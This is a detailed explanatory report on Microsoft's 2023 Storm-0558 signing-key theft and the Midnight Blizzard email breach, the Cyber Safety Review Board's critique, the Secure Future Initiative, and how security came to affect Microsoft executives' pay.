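Microsoft has no direct evidence that connects the two breaches. The attackers had opportunity and motive, which makes a connection plausible but does not show that the engineer's account could reach a copy of the key. Microsoft could also have missed another intrusion, as it missed the 2023 campaign until a customer reported it.

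### The crash-dump explanation and its correction

After discovering the forgeries, Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. They ranged from an insider copying the key when Microsoft created it to an adversary with a quantum computer powerful enough to break the underlying mathematics. For each hypothesis, teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened again.

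On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded. It published a detailed sequence of events:

1. In April 2021, the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory that engineers use to find the fault.
2. The software should have removed sensitive data from the snapshot, but a timing error left the signing key inside, and Microsoft's scans did not notice.
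3. Staff moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to a debugging area on the corporate network, where another scan missed the key.
4. Storm-0558 took over the account of the engineer, who had access to the debugging area.

Microsoft called this route the most probable but acknowledged that it had no logs showing the hackers copying the key, because it had not kept them long enough. Many security specialists welcomed its candor. The Stack's *A powerful key was stolen from one of the world's largest companies* quotes Jake Williams, formerly of the US National Security Agency, who thought Microsoft's post had set a new standard for transparency about incidents.

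Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key, which was a more basic problem with its account than the missing logs. Soon after publishing the post, the company realized that its statements were inaccurate. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November but left the post unchanged. When the board asked about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. It also told the board that the errors were "not material".

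Microsoft added a correction on March 12, 2024, six months after the original post and a week after telling the board that an update would come soon. It said it had found no crash dump containing the key. It also revised its description of the timing error, which had affected whether a crash dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. Microsoft's rules at the time did not forbid moving crash dumps out of that environment, but doing so was not part of the standard debugging process, contrary to the September post.

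By then, the board found, Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump any more probable than other explanations. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out of the secure environment and that Storm-0558 had then accessed it through the engineer's account. That remains possible, but without the crash dump there is little evidence for it except the 2021 intrusion.

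The board was right to reject Microsoft's view that the errors did not matter. The September post listed several steps in the supposed theft as corrected, so customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw that exposed the key. Microsoft could not be sure of that without knowing how the key was stolen. It also had not ruled out that Storm-0558 took other keys. The board later counted the delay in correcting the post among its reasons for criticizing Microsoft's security culture.

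### How much else the key could open

Microsoft's first posts named only Outlook.com and Exchange Online as affected. Wiz argued in July 2023 that the key's reach was much wider, because many other programs trusted the same published lists. Its estimate depended on whose accounts a program accepted:

- Programs that accepted personal Microsoft accounts were exposed if they used the newer version of Microsoft's sign-in protocol. They included SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive, as well as other companies' services with a "login with Microsoft" button.
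- Programs that accepted both personal and organizational accounts were exposed too. A forger could pose as any personal user, and as an organization's user if the developer had left out the same check as Exchange Online.
- Programs open to many organizations but not to personal accounts were at risk only if their developers had configured them to use the common list.
- Programs restricted to a single organization were safe.

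Wiz believed that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable. Microsoft replied that Wiz's post described "hypothetical attack scenarios" that it had not observed in practice, CRN reported. A Microsoft spokesperson also told The Washington Post that many of the claims were "speculative and not evidence-based".

The two positions are compatible, since Wiz described what the key could do and Microsoft described what it had seen the hackers do. The board later agreed with Wiz, concluding that Storm-0558 could have used the key on other Microsoft cloud applications and on outside programs that relied on Microsoft's sign-in system.

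Microsoft's evidence about where the key was actually used is strongest for its own services, where it could search its logs for the key, and weaker for programs run by other companies. Most of those programs did not record which key had signed a token, so their owners could not tell whether anyone had used a forgery. Wiz also pointed out that an intruder who entered such a program before Microsoft withdrew the key could have left another way back in. Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from alarm about it, but it explained its method in detail and thanked Microsoft for helping to check its post for technical accuracy. No public evidence shows that Storm-0558 used the key beyond email.

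### The first repairs

Microsoft (2023) disclosed the campaign on July 11. By then it had already cut off the hackers' access in several steps, and it added a protection for outside developers the next day:

| Date in 2023 | Repair |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Outlook Web Access stops renewing tokens through the flawed interface |
| June 27 | Outlook Web Access rejects tokens signed with the stolen key |
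| June 29 | Microsoft finishes replacing all consumer signing keys that were valid during the breach |
| July 3 | Microsoft blocks the stolen key for affected consumer accounts, so that tokens issued earlier stop working |
| July 12 | Microsoft adds the missing issuer check to its software kit for developers |

The first four dates come from Microsoft's July analysis and the last from Wiz. The board gives a conflicting date of June 24 for when Microsoft invalidated the key, but also says the company discovered the key's role on June 26. It cites Microsoft's July analysis for the June 24 date, but that analysis lists no repair on that day. Wiz's archived lists still included the key on June 27. The June 24 date is therefore probably a mistake.

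Microsoft issued the new consumer keys from the better-protected system it already used for organizations' keys. It increased that system's isolation from the corporate network, added automated alerts, and corrected the check in Exchange Online. Storm-0558 tried to make new tokens with the old key and failed. By July 4, the group had shut down the last known server it used for this work.

Microsoft could recommend two further fixes to its customers, but their developers had to make them. Any program that kept a saved copy of Microsoft's key list could go on accepting the stolen key until someone refreshed the copy, and programs without the issuer check needed the updated software.

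Microsoft has since strengthened its protection of signing keys much further, but it has not publicly established how it lost this one. Its April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, describes the new protections as a defense against the methods "that we suspect the actor used".

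## The launch of the initiative and the Midnight Blizzard breach

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative on November 2, 2023, less than four months after disclosing Storm-0558's campaign. Later that month, Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account. The group used that account to gain access to the email of the company's leaders.

### What Microsoft promised in November 2023

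Brad Smith introduced the program in Microsoft's *A new world of security* (2023). Its three parts were using AI to detect attacks, improving software engineering, and strengthening international rules on cyberattacks. The same day, Microsoft (2023) published an email to its engineers from Charlie Bell, its head of security, and two other executive vice presidents, Scott Guthrie and Rajesh Jha.

Smith wrote that Microsoft received more than 65 trillion signals a day from devices and services, far too many for people to search for signs of an intruder, but that AI could search them. Microsoft would offer similar AI tools to customers. Much of this work was already under way. Smith also asked governments to recognize cloud services as critical infrastructure and promise not to compromise them, which would depend on the cooperation of the same governments whose spies were attacking Microsoft.

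The engineering plans were more specific:

- Microsoft would move its signing keys into hardware security modules and confidential computing. It would replace them automatically and often, and no person would have access to them.
- All of Microsoft would use standard software libraries for sign-in, which outside developers could also use for free.
- Over the next year, more customers would get multifactor authentication by default. Microsoft would also apply 99 baseline security controls automatically to its own tenants.
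- A code-scanning tool called CodeQL would cover all commercial products, and more code would use programming languages that prevent common memory errors.
- Microsoft would halve the time it took to deal with flaws in its cloud.

The plans for keys and libraries addressed weaknesses that Storm-0558 had exploited, but neither Smith nor the engineering executives named the group or discussed Microsoft's mistakes. Smith wrote only that attackers had targeted cloud services that summer, "including at Microsoft". The executives set no date for moving the keys, gave no baseline for the 50% cut in repair time, and did not say who would be accountable for missed targets.

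Gates had told staff in 2002 to choose security when it conflicted with new features. Bell, Guthrie and Jha did not ask product teams to give anything up, and they expected their changes to speed up innovation too. They also credited Microsoft's earlier measures with creating "an embedded security culture", which the Cyber Safety Review Board called inadequate five months later.

Smith argued that the program was needed because attackers were growing more sophisticated. Basic precautions already stopped most attacks, he said, so the best-funded groups had developed new methods. The next breach, however, began with an account that lacked one of those precautions.

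### From a test account to the leaders' mailboxes

The review board did not investigate the Midnight Blizzard breach, so the public account of how it worked comes almost entirely from Microsoft. The company gave the most detail on January 25, in a guide for other organizations' security teams (Microsoft, 2024).

The group got in through a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts instead of many passwords on one, so that accounts are less likely to lock. Midnight Blizzard was especially careful, choosing a limited number of accounts, making few attempts, and sending its traffic through home internet connections, so the attempts came from constantly changing addresses that ordinary people also used. In late November it entered an account in an old Microsoft test tenant.

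The account did not have multifactor authentication, which would probably have stopped the attack at this stage. Microsoft acknowledged that its rules would have required it if the same team had set up the tenant in January 2024. Evidently Microsoft had not enforced those rules on this older tenant. If the company no longer needed the tenant, deleting it would have prevented the attack just as well.

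From the test account, the intruders took over an old OAuth application, also made for testing, that had high-level permissions in Microsoft's corporate environment. An application registered in one tenant can hold permissions in another, so controlling this one let them into the corporate environment. Microsoft did not explain who had granted the permissions or how the intruders took over the application. Multifactor authentication offers little protection against a hijacked application, so the usual safeguard is to review each application's permissions regularly and remove those it does not need, as Microsoft recommended to customers in the same guide.

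The intruders then created more OAuth applications, along with a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment. They used the old test application to grant the new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which lets a program open mailboxes without their owners signing in. Creating their own applications also gave them a way to keep their access if Microsoft reset the first account's password. A company can require a second person to approve such a powerful role, or at least set up an alert for when someone grants it. Microsoft pointed customers to a rule that detects when this role is granted, but did not say whether its own security staff had been using the rule in November.

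With that role, the applications could read mail through Exchange Web Services, an interface that lets programs work with mailboxes. Exchange Online can limit a program to particular mailboxes, but that would not have stopped intruders who could grant themselves a broader role. By then, Microsoft's best remaining defense was to notice the unusual activity quickly. Its security products can send an alert when an application suddenly starts reading large amounts of email.

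Microsoft discovered the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began, by reviewing logs of activity on this interface. It removed the group from the mailboxes on about January 13. Microsoft credited its logs and its knowledge of Midnight Blizzard for the discovery, but did not say what prompted the review.

### From stolen mail to source code

Microsoft (2024) disclosed the breach on January 19. The group had taken emails and attachments from "a very small percentage" of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and staff in cybersecurity and legal roles. It had first looked for information about itself, which would make sense for a spy agency trying to learn from Microsoft's research which of its operations and methods investigators had uncovered.

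Microsoft emphasized that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products. That classification was defensible, much like the one it had applied to Andrew Harris's warning about forged sign-ins. But customers could learn little from it about what had gone wrong, which was mostly in how Microsoft ran its own systems. The company did not disclose until the guide, six days later, that the account lacked multifactor authentication.

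In the January 19 post, Microsoft also said it had no evidence that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. On March 8, however, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to enter some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. The company still had no evidence that the group had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosted, and it gave no update on AI systems. The group had also increased some of its other activity, with up to ten times as many password sprays in February as in January, when the volume was already large.

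Removing Midnight Blizzard from the mailboxes in January did not end the attack. The stolen mail contained secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that could be used for further break-ins. Companies can reduce this risk by having staff share secrets through a protected store instead of by email, and by replacing any secret that may have leaked before an intruder tries it. Microsoft did not say which information the group used to enter the repositories, so it is unclear whether replacing secrets faster would have kept the group out.

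Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on January 19, reported the breach under the heading for material cybersecurity incidents. It stated that the company had not determined whether the breach was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. On March 8, Microsoft (2024) amended the filing to warn that the attack was continuing and that "further unauthorized access may occur". The company still had not determined whether a material financial effect was reasonably likely.

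### The customers in the stolen mail

Some of the secrets belonged to customers, who had emailed them to Microsoft. This put those customers at risk even if they had protected their own mailboxes well. Microsoft began contacting them as it found their secrets in the stolen messages.

US agencies were among the customers whose correspondence the group had taken. CISA sent federal agencies an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, on April 2, 2024, and made it public on April 11. In it, CISA called the theft a "grave and unacceptable risk" to agencies. The directive covered civilian agencies, but not the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

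Affected agencies had to do three main things:

- They had to act immediately on any password, token or other credential that they knew or suspected the group had obtained.
- By April 30, they had to reset credentials in the associated applications, shut down applications they no longer used, and search sign-in and token logs for signs of misuse.
- By the same date, they had to identify everything in their correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts and assess what its theft could mean for their security.

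Much of this depended on Microsoft, which agreed to give agencies metadata (descriptive details about each message) for stolen emails that contained secrets. It would supply metadata for the other stolen federal emails if a joint investigative task force asked. The directive came almost three months after Microsoft discovered the breach, which gave the group time to try any secret that nobody had replaced.

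Neither CISA nor Microsoft would say which agencies had lost email, according to Redmond Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Breach Hits Feds* (2024). CISA (2024) warned that organizations outside the federal government might also have been affected, and more victims emerged over the following months. In late June, Microsoft was still notifying customers who had corresponded with the compromised accounts, Rappler reported. The Russian government had never responded to the hacking allegations. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the breach had exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities.

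The Peace Corps, the US Agency for Global Media and the Department of Veterans Affairs were also among the victims. Veterans Affairs found that the group had used one set of stolen credentials to enter a test environment in Microsoft's cloud in about January, according to a statement quoted by the American Legion Department of California, a veterans' organization. The intrusion was small, but it shows that customers risked more than the loss of their correspondence. It also weakens the reassurance about customer environments in Microsoft's January post. The March statement about customer-facing systems could still be accurate, because an intruder with a valid password can enter one customer's area without compromising the service that hosts it.

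CISA closed the directive in January 2026, along with nine others. In its announcement, which HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* reproduces, CISA said the directive had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete. CISA did not say how many agencies had lost mail or how many stolen credentials the group had managed to use.

In its posts and filings from early 2024, Microsoft did not say how many mailboxes the group had opened, how many customers' secrets it had taken, which source code and internal systems it had reached, or whether it had changed any of the code. In March the investigation was still open, and it was unclear whether Microsoft had fully removed the intruders.

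### The two breaches compared

| | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Tokens forged with a stolen signing key, which Exchange Online wrongly accepted | A guessed password for an old test account, then an OAuth application with excessive permissions |
| Duration | At least six weeks in some mailboxes, May to June 2023 | Six or seven weeks from entry to removal from the mailboxes, November 2023 to January 2024; attempts to use stolen secrets continued into March |
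| Who detected it | The US State Department | Microsoft |
| Known losses | Mail from 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, including about 60,000 State Department emails | Mail from Microsoft's leaders and staff, customers' secrets and access to some source code |

Microsoft did better at detecting the Midnight Blizzard breach than the Storm-0558 breach, but the two lasted about equally long, and Midnight Blizzard was inside Microsoft's own corporate environment, where the company could set any alerts it wanted.

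Microsoft's most detailed promise in November 2023 was to protect signing keys better, but this would not have stopped Midnight Blizzard, which could grant its own applications permission to read Microsoft's email without forging tokens. The promise to apply 99 baseline controls to internal tenants was more relevant, but Microsoft had made it only weeks before the break-in. Both breaches involved an old asset that Microsoft had failed to retire or secure. Storm-0558 used a signing key that the company had meant to withdraw in 2021, and Midnight Blizzard used a test tenant that did not meet the company's current rules.

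Microsoft drew a similar lesson in its January 19 post and promised to apply its current security standards to its older systems immediately, even where this would disrupt the business. Removing unused tenants and applications later became a major part of the program, which Microsoft expanded in May 2024.

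## The review board's verdict and the expanded program

The Cyber Safety Review Board released its report on Storm-0558 on April 2, 2024 (Fortune, 2024), three weeks after Microsoft corrected its crash-dump post. The board found that the breach "was preventable and should never have occurred", and it blamed Microsoft's culture as well as its engineering. A month later, Microsoft expanded the Secure Future Initiative in response.

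### A board without subpoenas

The board began work in February 2022 under a 2021 executive order. The government modeled it in spirit on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, according to Schneier (2024) in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*. The review board studied major incidents and issued recommendations that companies were free to ignore. A later administration could end it because it was created by executive order, not by law. The government dismissed its members in 2025, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked*.

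The board had fewer resources than the crash investigators. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that the board's members were part-time and kept their regular jobs. Wheeler (2024), a security specialist, told a Senate committee that the board needed more than five staff. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), an official question-and-answer sheet, confirms that the board also had no subpoena authority to compel documents or testimony and relied on voluntary cooperation.

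The board wrote that Microsoft had cooperated fully and answered its questions as well as it could. Without subpoenas, though, the board could not check those answers against internal records that Microsoft chose not to share. Even a subpoena might not have revealed Microsoft's deliberations about the crash-dump post, because the company called them legally privileged.

Four board members did not take part because of possible conflicts of interest. One was the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, who worked at Google. Robert Silvers, the Homeland Security official who chaired the board, explained in the podcast interview *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024) that Google competes with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced Adkins, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another competitor, but government ethics lawyers found no conflict for him or the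 other 11 participants. Eight of the 12 were federal officials.

The board interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft, four other cloud providers (Amazon, Google, IBM and Oracle), and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Wiz. The board also heard from the State and Commerce Departments, Congressman Bacon's office, and US, British and Canadian security agencies. Several of the companies compete with Microsoft, which gave them a reason to present their own security favorably.

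### The seven grounds

The Cyber Safety Review Board gave seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate:

1. A series of avoidable errors by Microsoft allowed the breach to succeed.
2. Microsoft did not discover the theft of its signing key itself and relied on a customer to notice something wrong.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 Microsoft let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its corporate network.
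5. Microsoft left inaccurate public statements about the breach uncorrected for months.
6. In a separate breach, Midnight Blizzard reached sensitive corporate email, source code and internal systems.
7. National security, the economy and public safety depend on Microsoft's products, so the company must meet the highest standards.

These reasons differ in strength. Microsoft's importance justifies a high standard but is not evidence of how the company behaved. The board did not investigate the Midnight Blizzard breach, and nobody has shown that Storm-0558 obtained the key through the laptop.

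### From technical errors to culture

The board conceded that any one of the failings "might be understandable" on its own. But it argued that together they pointed to a problem with how Microsoft was run, because many separate safeguards, such as replacing the key on time or flagging forged tokens, could have stopped or limited the breach.

The missed chances are good evidence of weak risk management, but investigators can find them after almost any serious accident. The board also needed evidence of Microsoft's priorities to reach a conclusion about its culture. It cited the company's decision to stop rotating consumer keys without prioritizing an automated replacement, although Microsoft had already built one for Entra ID.

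The comparison with other cloud providers is stronger evidence. The board found that the other major providers had responded to Operation Aurora, the 2009 hacking campaign, by designing their identity systems to limit the damage from stolen keys. Besides Google's token records and Oracle's separate keys for each customer, the board cited Amazon, which avoided bearer tokens in its main system for controlling access. Amazon customers' software signs each request using a key with a very narrow scope. The signature authorizes only that action, so someone who copies a signed request can at most repeat it. These examples make it hard to argue that Microsoft could not have anticipated the threat or that the technology did not exist.

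The comparison has limits because the board learned about the other providers' controls mainly from the providers themselves and did not publish a full list of which company had which control. It said that at least one major provider used each practice it recommended, but this does not mean that every competitor used them all, so a company could trail the leader on every measure and still be about average.

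Unlike a check that an engineer omits by accident, the inaccurate crash-dump post was something Microsoft knowingly left online for months. Silvers told Pell and colleagues that the delay in correcting it was one reason the board began to question the company's culture. The delay is better evidence of a lack of candor than of low spending on security, since a company can invest heavily and still be slow to admit mistakes.

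A single breach is a small sample, and the government picked this one because it was serious. An equally close look at a competitor's worst failure might have produced a similar list of failings. The board also concluded that Microsoft had given security investment too low a priority, but it published no figures on the company's security budget or staffing.

Still, the board had evidence of several failings over several years, in different parts of the company, including the staff who managed keys, the mail developers, and the people responsible for public statements. The Midnight Blizzard breach added a second case. The SolarWinds campaign could have added a third, but the board did not review it, a choice that DFRLab (2024) called controversial. In interviews that ProPublica published two months after the board's report, former employees described similar priorities.

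There is strong evidence that Microsoft neglected the security of its consumer sign-in system for years. The evidence for a company-wide problem is weaker but still substantial. In *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, security specialist Adam Shostack called the board's report a "well-earned rebuke" and said he thought the board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

Microsoft largely accepted the verdict. In April a spokesperson told TechTarget that recent events showed the need for "a new culture of engineering security". In *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, his written testimony to Congress that June, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

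Smith disagreed with the board on one point when he appeared before the House Homeland Security Committee. Representative Rob Menendez asked whether Microsoft had drifted away from the Gates memo, as the board had concluded, and Smith said no, according to the committee's transcript. He suggested that as Microsoft hired more security experts, other employees came to think they could leave security to those experts. But that would also be a change in culture, and it is compatible with much of what the board found.

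### The first four recommendations

The board made 25 recommendations, including technical advice to all cloud providers on protecting keys and tokens. The first four dealt with Microsoft's culture:

1. **A public plan with dates.** Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors should focus directly on security culture. They should publish a plan for reforms across the company and all its products, with specific timelines, and hold leaders at every level accountable for carrying it out.
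2. **Security before features.** Microsoft should consider telling its teams to give new features a lower priority until security had improved substantially. In every case, it should assess and address the security risks of a feature before releasing it.
3. **Responsibility at the top.** Microsoft and other cloud providers should take responsibility for their customers' security. Senior leaders should make it a business priority, reward it internally and require it in product design.
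4. **No extra charge for security logs.** Cloud providers should include the logs that customers need to detect and investigate intrusions in their basic service.

The board asked Microsoft for a plan with dates, but asked it only to "consider" holding back features.

### Microsoft's answer in May 2024

Microsoft responded on May 3 with a memo from its chief executive, Satya Nadella, to all employees and a longer post by Charlie Bell, its head of security. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, Nadella (2024) told staff that when security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security". He said this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features or continued support for old systems. Gates had given the same instruction about features in 2002, and Nadella's addition of old systems was useful after the two recent breaches.

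Bell (2024) set out three principles in *Security above all else*. Secure by design means security comes first when Microsoft designs a product. Secure by default means protections are already on, require no extra effort and are not optional. Secure operations means Microsoft keeps improving its controls and monitoring as threats change.

The previous November, Microsoft (2023) had described three areas of engineering work: software development, identity protections and faster responses to vulnerabilities. Bell replaced them with six "pillars", which contained 28 objectives:

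| Pillar | What it covers | Main objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Protect identities and secrets | Sign-in systems, signing keys and passwords | Keep keys in protected hardware and replace them automatically; check tokens more strictly; give every user phishing-resistant multifactor authentication |
| Protect tenants and isolate production systems | Microsoft's own tenants and the systems that run its cloud | Remove unused and outdated systems; apply basic protections to every tenant; limit users and applications to the permissions they need |
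| Protect networks | The networks that connect Microsoft's production systems | Keep an inventory of what is connected; divide networks into isolated sections so intruders cannot move freely |
| Protect engineering systems | Source code and the tools for building and releasing software | List all software assets; restrict access to code; use standard, controlled release processes |
| Monitor and detect threats | Security logs and the detection of intruders | Keep all security logs for two years; give customers six months of "appropriate" logs; detect unusual activity automatically |
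| Accelerate response and remediation | Fixing vulnerabilities and informing customers | Fix serious cloud flaws faster; publish more about their causes; make public statements more accurate |

The plan dealt with both breaches more directly than the November version had. The identity objectives covered the kinds of weaknesses that Storm-0558 had exploited, and the tenant objectives covered old test accounts and applications with excessive permissions, which Midnight Blizzard had used. The aim of more accurate public statements addressed a specific criticism in the board's report. Bell reported early results, including the removal of 730,000 applications that were outdated or did not meet the new standards.

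### Targets without deadlines

Bell wrote that the plan aligned with all four recommendations to Microsoft, but it lacked the "specific timelines" that the first one called for. Microsoft promised 100% coverage of something, such as user accounts or source code, in 18 of the 28 objectives. None of the objectives had a completion date, so outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft was behind schedule.

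One target became vaguer. Microsoft had announced in November that it would halve the time it took to deal with serious cloud flaws, but Bell promised only to deal with them faster.

Microsoft set firmer schedules for management oversight than for the technical work. Senior executives would review progress every week and the board of directors every quarter. In June, Smith added that new rules linking executives' bonuses to security would take effect on July 1. These measures answered the review board's call for attention and accountability from Microsoft's leaders, but customers still did not know when the company expected to finish protecting its keys or securing its tenants.

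Microsoft (2024) published a chart matching its actions to the board's recommendations. For the first four, it listed the chief executive's mandate and weekly oversight, a new way of organizing the work, the pay commitment, and longer retention of logs. The chart had no entry for publishing deadlines or for deferring features. Its entry on logs omitted price, although Microsoft had promised in July 2023 to provide more logs at no extra charge.

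Menendez asked Smith at the June hearing whether Microsoft would publish deadlines. Smith said yes, but that the company would need to decide with CISA how much detail to release, because officials in Moscow could read it too. The concern is reasonable for specific weaknesses, because attackers could learn from a deadline how long they have to exploit one. It is less convincing for broad goals such as giving every employee phishing-resistant sign-in. Microsoft later published figures on how much of this work it had completed, and attackers can also use those to get some idea of what remains.

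In his May interview, Silvers called Bell's post a very detailed plan, praised Nadella's message and welcomed Microsoft's agreement to carry out every recommendation. He did not mention the missing dates.

### Whether features gave way

Neither Nadella nor Bell announced a general pause in feature work. At the hearing, Representative Laurel Lee asked Smith whether Microsoft was holding back any products or features to focus on security. He replied that the company had moved people to security work, so other things "may have slowed down or stopped", but he named none. He also said he was not aware of any change to Microsoft's revenue projections.

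Lee also asked about Recall, a planned Windows feature that stores images of a user's screen. Before the hearing, GeekWire had questioned why Microsoft went ahead with Recall if security came first. Smith said Recall had not yet launched, and that Microsoft had set it to be off by default and added encryption. These were real security changes to one product, but the board had suggested that Microsoft give features a lower priority across its cloud and other products.

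The size of the effort is the best evidence that Microsoft set other work aside. Smith testified that the company had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the program, or about 15% of the workforce figure he gave at the hearing. In April 2025 Microsoft put the total at 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, which is about 31,000 person-years. An effort that large probably delayed some features, unless much of it was security work that Microsoft would have done anyway. The company did not give a breakdown. The 2002 halt took only about 1,400 person-years, but Microsoft could identify exactly what work had stopped, which was all new Windows code for two months.

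## Executive pay, staff reviews and leadership changes, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft began tying part of its top executives' bonuses to security on July 1, 2024, the first day of its 2025 fiscal year. Until then the bonus formula had no category for security, so neither the Storm-0558 breach nor the Midnight Blizzard breach automatically reduced any executive's bonus. Satya Nadella asked the board to reduce his anyway, and the directors cut it by just over half.

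### How Microsoft sets executive pay

Microsoft's senior executives receive a salary, an annual cash bonus and stock. The company explains the rules each fall in its proxy statement, a document for shareholders about to vote on directors and pay. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024), Nadella's fiscal 2024 salary was $2.5 million, his target bonus was three times that, or $7.5 million, and his target stock award was $50 million. With results exactly on target, he would have earned $60 million, five-sixths of it in stock.

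Revenue and operating income determined 70% of his bonus. Microsoft set a target for each in advance and calculated the score from the result. The other 30% depended on the directors' judgment of his work in three equally weighted categories: product and strategy; customers and stakeholders; and culture, diversity and sustainability. A score of 100% in a category earned the target amount, and the maximum was 200%. For the other executives whose pay Microsoft disclosed in detail, financial results and judgment each counted for half.

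A committee of four directors scored those executives. All the independent directors scored Nadella, considering comments from his senior executives and his self-evaluation. Microsoft did not disclose the pay of Charlie Bell, its head of security, in 2024 or 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether the breaches affected his bonus.

Nadella's stock award depends on results over three years, and none of the measures used in fiscal 2024 concerned security. They were growth in revenue from Azure, Microsoft's other cloud services, search advertising and Xbox, along with visits to LinkedIn. Microsoft then adjusts the number of shares according to how its shareholders' returns compare with those of other large US companies.

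For fiscal 2025, Microsoft merged the first two judgment categories and added a security category, which covers each executive's contribution to the Secure Future Initiative. The security category determines 10% of Nadella's bonus and about 17% of the other executives' bonuses. The financial measures kept their full weight, and the revised stock measures still did not include security.

### Nadella's bonus for fiscal 2024

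Fiscal 2024 ran from July 2023 to June 2024, so it included the disclosure of both breaches and the Cyber Safety Review Board's verdict. It was also a very good year for the business. Microsoft's financial results earned a score of 138.08%. The directors gave Nadella 150%, 160% and 145% in the three judgment categories, an average of 151.67%. The formula then worked as follows:

- Financial results: 70% of 138.08% is 96.66%.
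- Directors' judgment: 30% of 151.67% is 45.50%.
- Total: 142.16% of the $7.5 million target, or $10.66 million.

The directors' scores are hard to reconcile with the review board's findings. Nadella scored well above target for culture, although the review board had just called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The directors praised him under product and strategy for reaffirming security as the top priority. They also credited him for the response to the breaches, but the formula contained no obvious deduction for the failings that led to them.

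Nadella asked the directors to depart from the formula, and they reduced his payment to $5.2 million. The compensation committee told shareholders in a letter that the reduction reflected his "personal accountability" for the speed and focus that the security changes required. The committee called his leadership exceptional and did not mention the Cyber Safety Review Board. None of the other four executives took a cut. Brad Smith received his full $3.64 million, with credit for helping to develop the Secure Future Initiative.

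Nadella's total pay still rose to $79.1 million, from $48.5 million the year before, NBC Los Angeles reported. The $5.46 million he gave up was about 6% of what he would otherwise have received. Most of the rise came from stock. His target stayed at $50 million, but accounting rules require Microsoft to report the awards' estimated value, which a rising share price had pushed well above the target.

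### The two following years

Microsoft published its first security score for Nadella in the 2025 proxy statement. The directors gave him 140%, the lowest of his three judgment scores but still far above target. They cited five achievements:

- He had led the Secure Future Initiative and committed a large engineering staff to it.
- Microsoft had made measurable progress in all six of the program's pillars.
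- It had launched a program to share intelligence with European governments and nonprofits.
- He had worked with government leaders on responses to cyberattacks.
- Microsoft had given security assistance to more nonprofits, including over 700 rural US hospitals.

Only the second item directly concerns whether Microsoft's own systems had become safer, and the directors gave no figures for it. The number of engineers measures effort. The help for hospitals and European governments may be valuable, but it does not address weaknesses in Microsoft's own systems, such as the failure to retire an old signing key.

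Shareholders can check the financial scores much more easily because Microsoft publishes the minimum, target and maximum for revenue and operating income, along with the results. In fiscal 2025, revenue was about 0.5% below target, and the revenue score was 95.81%. For security, Microsoft published neither a target nor a rule for turning progress into a score, so nobody outside the company can tell what results would have earned Nadella a score of 100% or 180%.

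The next year his total pay fell to $90.6 million, although his cash bonus went up. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the decline to weaker Xbox revenue.

| Nadella's pay, in millions of dollars | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cash bonus | 5.2 (10.7 under the formula) | 9.6 | 10.3 |
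| Stock, at its reported value | 71.2 | about 84 | 77.5 |
| Total, including small extras | 79.1 | 96.5 | 90.6 |

The 2024 breakdown comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the 2025 figures for stock and total pay come from Windows Central. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* gives the 2026 figures, citing The Seattle Times.

### How much of the money depends on security

The security category made up 10% of Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus in fiscal 2025, or $750,000. He scored 140%, so he received $1.05 million for it, about 1% of his total pay. The maximum was $1.5 million. If he had scored 160% for security, as he did for products and customers, he would have received $150,000 more.

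Growth in Xbox revenue counted for 15% of the stock measures that year. At target, it was worth about $7.5 million of the chief executive's pay, ten times the amount tied directly to security.

Security affects a somewhat larger share of the other executives' pay, though the share is still small. Smith's target pay in fiscal 2025 was about $23 million, including a $2.5 million bonus. His security score could change his pay by up to about $830,000, or 3.6% of the target total.

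A serious breach could also reduce executives' pay indirectly, if customers left and the share price fell. The two breaches had no such visible effect. Revenue grew 16% in fiscal 2024, and shareholders earned a 32% return. Nadella's stock award for the three years ending in June 2024, which covered both breaches, paid out at 157.55% of its target number of shares.

Under its policy, Microsoft can recover pay it has already awarded if it corrects its financial statements, or if an executive committed, knew about or deliberately ignored a significant legal or compliance violation. A breach caused by poor security would not be enough by itself.

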